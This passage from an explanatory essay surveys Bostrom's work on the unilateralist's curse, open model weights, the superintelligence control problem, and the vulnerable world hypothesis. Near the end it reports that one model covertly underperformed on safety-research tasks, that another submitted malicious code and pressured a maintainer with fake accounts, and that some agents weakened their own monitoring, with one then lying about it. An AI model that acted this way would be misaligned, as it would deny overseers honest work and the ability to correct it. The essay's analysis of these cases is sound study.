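Self-interest has the opposite effect. If the prospect of profit adds half a point to every estimate, the chance that at least one of five actors takes the harmful step rises from 58% to 84%. This extra risk comes from bias rather than the curse, but a policymaker has to deal with both.

The hardest objection to the principle of conformity comes from history. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that wrong. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) also discussed Galileo, who defied the Catholic Church. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede that the world might well be worse off if everyone had followed the principle in the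 past.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies. People may remember the dissenters who were right and forget the others. Ellsberg might have won an imaginary vote that included the American public. And past societies may have punished dissent so heavily that the curse brought the amount of independent action closer to the ideal. If so, removing only the curse would have made things worse. The paper suggests that this pressure has weakened in science, where prizes now go to whoever is first.

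*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, disputes this. Dissenters still face lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions, and the essay concludes that people who want to stop something should argue from its specific harms rather than from a general rule. That is good advice when somebody can identify the harms in advance, which Austin's neighbours might not have been able to do.

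Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom and Sandberg at FHI, replied to the paper in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He pointed out that many institutions already catch individual mistakes. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of testing will follow. The curse is most dangerous where no such checks exist, which he thought was true of rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He put future AI in all three groups.

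### Openness and structured access

The release of an AI model can fit the theory closely, because if several companies have similar models, the first to publish an open-weight model decides for all of them. Anyone can then download, copy and alter its trained parameters, so the company cannot correct a mistake by changing the safeguards or blocking a user, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers.

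Bostrom examined the question of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), a year after the paper on the curse. OpenAI had recently made openness part of its public identity, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom thought openness would do mostly good in the near term by spreading useful technology cheaply, but he worried about the last stage before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, no developer has much of a lead, and one that needs six more months to make its system controllable may have to give up first place to get them. With enough competitors, he expected at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

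This argument follows the reasoning of the unilateralist's curse without using the name, but it does not require good intentions, since the team that goes ahead might be greedy or careless. Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy was best. He considered openness about safety techniques almost entirely good, and thought outsiders might be especially useful for spotting risks, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will capture all the benefits of AI. A developer could share its work early and stop later, but then nobody could rely on its promise to share.

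In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022), then at Oxford, proposed a middle way between publishing a model and hiding it. Developers would let people use the model without giving them the means to copy or change it. His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an online interface. OpenAI could forbid uses such as spam, watch for violations and change the rules later.

He argued that publishing only part of a model rarely works. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't do anything with the model until they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction, so no partial release allowed only the good uses.

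The obvious criticism of structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replied that governments could set the rules for access, and that freely available copies let people use a technology but give them no say in how others use it. Structured access makes one developer's mistakes easier to undo, but it cannot stop another developer from publishing. In the chapter, Shevlane thanks Bostrom and cites two of his works, but not the paper on the curse.

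### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open weights in 2026

Open models are now close to the best closed ones. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the weights' publication in early November. Even a compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026), so few people can run it at home, but a criminal group could rent the computers to do so.

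Moonshot noticed during training that the model was getting better at hacking, although nobody was training it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in the training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and measured how often the model could exploit them to run code of its choice.

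| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) is the source of the DeepSeek and K3 figures. The removals doubled the share of flaws the model failed to exploit, but it still exploited four out of five, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

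AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a sensible response to the curse, because a developer that adds nothing to what attackers already have cannot be the one whose mistake decides the outcome. But the company compared its model with closed models that had been public for at least three months, and their owners can still cut off an attacker. DeepSeek's model is a more relevant comparison because it is open. K3.1 Pro did slightly worse than DeepSeek's model on this test, but would have done better without the removals. DeepSeek's model also limits what Moonshot's restraint can achieve, because attackers can choose whichever open model has the fewest precautions.

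Each government could make the decision for its whole country, but the same problem can then arise between countries. Bostrom and colleagues warned that if everyone defers to national law, the country that views a step most favourably will be the one to allow it. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find software flaws. These rules would bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, but not developers elsewhere.

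Official documents on open weights contain parts of this reasoning but do not frame the problem as a unilateralist's curse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open weights. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised monitoring the risks of open weights but not restricting them for the time being. It considered how much risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology, not how many developers could release them. The European Union's AI Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, unless they pose a systemic risk. People could recognize that release is irreversible without reading the 2016 paper, so these documents are poor evidence that it influenced policy.

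### The case for open release

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it directly and lets organizations run it without depending on a foreign company or sending that company their data. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check old software that few security experts look at. Developers also have commercial and strategic motives, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, so their estimates of the public benefit may not be neutral.

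A stronger argument is that withholding a model may delay the wrong people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models attackers and defenders who can each find a substitute for a withheld AI model. If criminals can get a similar tool in two months and a hospital's software supplier needs a year, withholding gives the criminals a ten-month advantage. If the supplier is faster, withholding protects the hospital. The paper compares four policies and finds that each is best under some conditions: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions.

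The unilateralist's curse assumes that a release is harmful and shows how likely it is that somebody will go ahead with it. It cannot settle whether the release is harmful, and the answer may differ between capabilities in the same model. If a model can find software flaws, defenders can use it to fix them, often within days. Expert help with making a virus is much less useful to defenders, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that open weights have clear benefits but calls it irresponsible to publish models that can create weapons of mass destruction.

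## The control problem for superintelligence

Restraint among AI developers does little good if a careful developer cannot make its system do what it intends. This is called the control problem. Mathematicians had worried about it for more than fifty years before *Superintelligence* appeared.

### From the bottle factory to the paperclip factory

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. By 1960 a checkers program could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that people may understand what a fast machine is doing only when it is too late to switch it off. He expected machines to follow instructions as literally as magic does in folk tales. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt before he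 learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Others expected machines to become more intelligent than people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would at some stage "take control". In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described a machine that could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He later called this an "intelligence explosion". In 1965 he wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

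Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, treated the worry as a design problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked how to build AI systems that would benefit people and not harm them, however much the systems improved. He ruled out methods that relied on the system having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not constrain an AI by force. Bostrom and his co-editor included Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) in FHI's first essay collection.

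Bostrom outlined most of his argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), published two years before FHI opened. He noted that the designers of a superintelligence would choose its original motivations, which need not resemble human ones. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He thought that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

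### The two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A system could use its intelligence to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

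Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals, of which he names five. The table uses one of his examples of a final goal, calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

| Intermediate goal | How it helps with pi | When it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A system that has stopped running calculates nothing | The program can copy itself, so no single copy matters much |
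| Keeping its final goal | A system with a new goal would stop calculating | A change of goal would win the trust of useful partners |
| Improving its own intelligence | It could find faster methods | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | It could get more digits from each computer | The technology costs more to develop than it is worth |
| More resources | It could build more computers | Strong rivals already hold the resources |

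The last column comes from Bostrom's own qualifications, which popular accounts usually omit. He credits the idea behind the second thesis to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 described "basic drives" that advanced AI systems would share. Bostrom named the two theses and combined them.

Together they imply that a superintelligence need not hate people to be dangerous. A system built to calculate pi could use the matter and energy that people depend on, and people might try to turn it off. It might cooperate with them as long as doing so produced more digits. If its situation changed so that destroying humanity would produce more, Bostrom wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

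### Why the answer has to come first

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, added an argument about speed. He distinguished a slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff improbable, and set out the reasons with a simple formula:

Rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improvement

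He calls the two quantities "optimization power" and "recalcitrance". Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with the system's ability. How fast it improves then depends on whether further improvements get harder. In the invented example below, the system does all the work, its effort is proportional to its ability, and its ability first doubles after a year.

| Effect of each doubling on difficulty | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
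|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Doubles it | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

Self-improvement alone therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Bostrom expected improvement to be easy around the human level for several reasons. Programmers might have lacked only one insight, and finding it could carry a system straight past human ability. A system that had just learned to read well could get through the Library of Congress in weeks. Its owners could also run it on more computers. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to one of the book's critics from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, treats abilities separately. A system might rapidly improve at programming, for instance, while its grasp of physics or psychology lagged far behind.

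Speed matters because engineers normally make a technology safe by testing it, releasing it gradually and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. Bostrom thinks this approach fails with a superintelligence. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak enough for people to change or stop it, and to pursue its real goals once they no longer could. He calls this switch the treacherous turn. If such a system also gained a decisive advantage over everyone else, it could prevent any later correction. Developers would therefore need to install a working method of control before the first system became superintelligent.

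Bostrom did not claim that any of this was close or certain. In his preface, he warned that many of the book's points "are probably wrong", but he thought other published views were worse, including the view that people could safely ignore the subject.

### Limiting what a system can do or shaping what it wants

Bostrom's book treats control as an unusual case of the principal–agent problem, which arises whenever one person acts on another's behalf. In a summary republished by IEET, the legal scholar John Danaher gives the example of hiring someone to find you a house. The house-hunter knows more than you do about how hard he looked, and won't have to live there. Employers manage such problems with background checks and audits. Bostrom doubts these would work on an agent far more intelligent than its employer.

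Nick Bostrom divides possible solutions to the control problem into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. He describes four types of each and finds a weakness in every one.

| Method | Basic idea | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Capability control* | | |
| Boxing | Restrict the system's contact with the outside world | People still have to communicate with it, and it may manipulate them |
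| Incentives | Arrange rewards so that cooperation pays | It may distrust the people who control the rewards |
| Stunting | Limit its speed, memory or information | Too much makes it useless, and too little leaves it dangerous |
| Tripwires | Monitor it and shut it down at warning signs | It may evade them, and impatient developers may weaken them |
| *Motivation selection* | | |
| Direct specification | Write down the right rules or goals | Nobody can foresee how they will apply in every case |
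| Domesticity | Give it modest aims and a narrow field of action | Its idea of a small effect may differ from ours |
| Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection | A small error in the procedure could be disastrous |
| Augmentation | Start with a mind that has good motives, such as a human one, and enhance it | Enhancement may magnify its flaws or corrupt it |

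Modest goals are harder to specify than they look. Suppose a system's goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It has no reason to make more, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. Unless its designers give it a reason to stop, it can keep checking forever and build ever more computers to do so.

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), Danaher compares direct specification to drafting laws, since lawmakers never foresee every case. *Superintelligence 14*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, is less pessimistic. It argues that the stories of disastrous goals show only that a few people thinking briefly have not found a watertight one, and that nobody knows what a thousand researchers could do in ten years.

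Other readers thought Bostrom had overlooked easier solutions. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who wondered why people could not shut down the power station. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. On Bostrom's account, both remedies work only until a system can prevent them, since according to the second thesis it already has a reason to. The economist Robin Hanson argued that we trust our neighbours, whatever their values, because we share institutions with them, and that AI systems could be subject to the same institutions. His proposal is more promising if many AI systems keep one another in check than if one becomes far stronger than the rest.

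Limiting one system also doesn't limit the systems other people build. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because both gain time that a less careful developer can use to get ahead.

### Doubts about the theses

Some philosophers reject orthogonality because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower thesis that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

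Even if the orthogonality thesis is true and a superintelligent system could have almost any goal, the thesis does not show which goals developers are likely to produce. It therefore cannot establish by itself that the danger is large. For that, Bostrom also needed the claim, which he made more tentatively, that a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

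The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis mathematically in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and towards choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the thesis supports a prediction of catastrophe only weakly. A defender could answer that developers do not pick goals at random, but want systems that complete long and difficult tasks, and that money and computing power help with many of those.

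The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that good behaviour would be so hard to specify. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) suggested replacing a theory of ethics with a selection of admirable people who are now dead. The system could read their biographies and avoid anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A current language model can make a reasonable guess at what Gandhi would have thought of a plan, so the proposal seems less fanciful than it did in 2014. The usual reply, based on the orthogonality thesis, is that a system can know what people would disapprove of without being motivated to avoid it.

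Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares Bostrom's view of AI safety to sceptical theism. Sceptical theists argue that a terrible event does not count against God's goodness, because God may have reasons that people cannot understand. Bostrom similarly holds that an AI's good behaviour does not count in favour of its safety, because the AI may be hiding its goals. If good behaviour can never reassure us, it is hard to know when to trust such a system. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking for evidence other than behaviour, such as by studying a model's internal workings or checking whether it can tell a test from real use.

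### Superintelligence without a superintelligent agent

The most developed alternative came from FHI itself. In the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that Bostrom and others had concentrated on the wrong kind of machine. He expected AI to arrive as a growing range of services, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or writing a program. Each system would do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. Some services would develop new AI systems, so progress could accelerate without any single system rewriting itself. Together, the services could surpass people at everything, including AI research, without any of them having long-term goals of its own.

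Drexler accepted that a superintelligent agent would be dangerous, but he thought nobody needed to build one to get the benefits. He also thought people could use AI services to defend themselves if somebody did build one. Instrumental convergence applies much less to a system that does one job, because such a system gains little from money or survival after the job is finished. Developers could also have one system propose a plan and unrelated systems criticize it.

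The main objection is that agents are more useful. In an essay three years before Drexler's report, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a system that acts on its own will outperform one that only advises, so customers will pay for agents. Bostrom had also warned in *Superintelligence* that a tool that searches widely enough for solutions may find one that does the job in a harmful, unintended way.

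Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses, professions and laws adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. They also argue that the property to worry about is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, power does not follow automatically from intelligence, since people gained it mostly through tools and institutions. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) had similarly distinguished intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems using technology.

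On this view, control depends on ordinary engineering as well as alignment. A company can audit a system, restrict its permissions and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think the paperclip disaster is unlikely because no firm would put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work. A system that took its instructions literally enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at that earlier work.

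This answer works well for the bottle factory but poorly for the treacherous turn, because a system that takes instructions too literally fails its early trials, while a deceptive one passes them. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI systems can recognize trials and behave differently in them, which researchers can now investigate.

### How well the 2014 picture fits today's models

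In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Adler points out that the book's argument is about superintelligence, not current systems. Bostrom's argument is also about superintelligence, but researchers can still use today's models to test whether he was right about how superintelligent systems would develop.

Bostrom's account of the control problem does not fit the goals of current models well. He imagined programmers writing a final goal into a machine that knew little about people. Developers instead train a model on a vast amount of human writing and then adjust its behaviour, which leaves it with a mixture of human-like dispositions and no single goal that anyone can identify. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when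 researchers described coding tasks as safety research, against 16% when they described matched tasks as work on capabilities. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching models to evade monitors. This was still a failure of control, although it came from something like a conscience rather than the single-minded pursuit of a goal, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that makes paperclips.

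An AI system can know that an action is wrong and still take it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards turned off and access to the internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. This is awkward for Davis, whose proposal needs a system to act on its moral knowledge. It is also awkward for Drexler, because giving the model a limited task did not limit the methods it used.

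There is also some evidence that tests can mislead. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. One agent then falsely denied it. Bostrom would predict such behaviour from a system protecting its goal. OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent with a task, but had no satisfying explanation.

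The idea of a fast takeoff has held up least well. Several companies have models of similar ability, and the best open-weight models are only months behind, so nobody has a decisive advantage. One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump also no longer applies. He supposed that a system might reach human level before reading humanity's libraries, but developers now begin by training models on large collections of text. His other reasons remain. By Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, so it was closer to Drexler's automated research than to a machine rewriting itself in secret.

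### From "control problem" to "loss of control"

Few researchers now use the term "control problem". Around the end of 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell began writing about "value alignment", and MIRI published a research agenda on "aligning" superintelligence with human interests. "Alignment" soon became the name of the field. Bostrom's website now describes his 2003 paper as being about "what is now called the AI alignment problem".

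"Alignment" covers only half of the control problem, because it refers to a system's goals and leaves out its capabilities. The word "control" has since returned for the other half. In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit in California, began using "AI control" for precautions meant to work even if a model is trying to defeat them. These precautions have much in common with Bostrom's tripwires.

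Governments settled on a third term, "loss of control", which names the bad outcome and requires no view about machines having goals.

| Document | Treatment of control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Political statement by 28 countries and the EU |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Repeats the same phrase in a recital | Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties |
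| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, 2025 | Makes loss of control one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Binding law |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Describes AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Scientific advice |

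The first two rows show one official text borrowing from another, and the recital attributes the concern to "international approaches". The code of practice comes closest to Bostrom's reasoning. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists deception, self-improvement, "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible sources. Apart from deception, these closely resemble items in his 2012 list. But none of the four legal and political texts cites him, and by 2025 the ideas were so common among AI safety researchers that the drafters could have found them elsewhere.

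SB 53 requires developers to notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if they lose control of a frontier model and it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Because deception has to be noticed before it can be reported, this duty doesn't cover the undetected deception that worried Bostrom.

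The official term, "loss of control", is also broader than the control problem. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* included a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. This can happen without any AI system resisting people. The 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

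### Superintelligence becomes a political word

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Like Bostrom, they wanted the control problem solved first, but he had not asked for a ban in 2014, and public consent played a much smaller part in his argument. Scientific consensus may be very hard to reach, because scientists would have to agree that a machine was safe before anyone had built it.

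A year later, on 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a government body called the "Super Intelligence Force," led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Companies had been using "superintelligence" in the names of their laboratories since at least 2024, so the name is weak evidence that anyone in the White House had read the book.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 contains more of Bostrom's reasoning. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In the book's terms, each limit is a tripwire based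 on ability, and developers in a hurry may move it, a weakness Bostrom identified.

Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Companies already calculate perplexity during training, and it tends to fall smoothly as models grow.

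Perplexity is an odd measure of distance from human ability, however. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, though those models could do very little else as well as a person. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training could make a model much more capable while hardly changing the official figure.

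### Bostrom on when to go ahead

Bostrom (2026) makes a case for not waiting very long in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure ageing and most diseases.

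The paper counts only the interests of people alive now. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Compared with never building superintelligence, launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). This limit is much lower if medical advances extend life by less.

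| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk | If life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

A more realistic choice is between launching superintelligence now and launching it later, when safety research has reduced the risk. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, roughly 2.5% of them die each year. If launching today carries a 20% risk and each year of research halves it, waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 90%, a gain that far outweighs the deaths during that year. The third year of waiting raises it only from 95% to 97.5%, which barely outweighs the deaths. If research reduced the risk by only a tenth each year, the benefit of waiting even the first year would at most equal the loss from deaths. In most of Bostrom's own cases, the best delay is zero or a few years, although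 it is longer if people care less about the distant future than the near future.

Nick Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach superintelligence quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

These results depend heavily on whose interests count. In Bostrom's 2013 argument about existential risk, the lives of future people outweighed almost everything else, so a delay of centuries would be worthwhile if it made extinction slightly less likely. He has not retracted that argument, and he leaves the question of future generations to later work. *Superintelligence* already had a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". A government that quoted the 97% figure as his overall view would be misusing it.

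Yudkowsky and Soares, whom the paper criticizes, can accept its arithmetic. They regard disaster as almost certain if anybody builds superintelligence with present methods, and under the simple formula a risk above 97% is too high to justify a launch. Other objections apply even at lower risks. A heart patient consents to surgery, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, many of whom might refuse. People alive now also care about more than their own lifespans. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do would lose its point if we knew that humanity would end soon after us. If he is right, extinction is worse even for existing people than the sum of their individual deaths, and they should accept less risk than the formula allows.

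The advice to pause at the last moment is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's book. A late pause lets researchers study the actual system instead of guessing about it. But Bostrom argued in 2014 that good behaviour is least reliable as evidence of safety at this stage, because a system close to superintelligence may understand that it is being tested. Whether a pause of a few months would make deployment much safer therefore depends on finding tests that such a system could not recognise as tests.

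## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Superintelligence could destroy the civilization that invents it, and so might other inventions that nobody has thought of yet. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits this to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

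### A bomb made of glass and metal

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Physicists learned this only by investigating. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had realized that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Secrecy would not have lasted. Szilard's real attempt at secrecy only partly succeeded, and other physicists would eventually have made the same discovery. If the US government then closed every university physics department, it couldn't explain why without revealing the secret, and the banned students would speculate until some of them guessed it. The government could confiscate glass and batteries instead, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years. In Bostrom's optimistic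 scenario, the loss of a few cities leads to police raids on homes, paid informants and on-the-spot executions for owning banned materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken to make any more, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) explains why the story is less fanciful than it sounds. Electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs only about $50,000, so nuclear weapons must be expensive for other reasons. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen it releases. A chemist with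 a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. If he is right, the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they knew enough chemistry to cause it.

### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

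- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely for money, power or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

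"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen percent of the population, about 1.2 billion people today, is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

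This threshold is much lower than extinction. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in governance. He thought that even people who distrust surveillance would accept more of it if it were necessary to stop the occasional destruction of whole regions. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but sets it aside.

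Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the world could leave the default condition in time.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes", the glass-and-metal bomb |
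| 2a | A few powerful actors gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike", a world where whoever launches nuclear missiles first survives |
| 2b | A great many actors gain incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people go ahead in good faith | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

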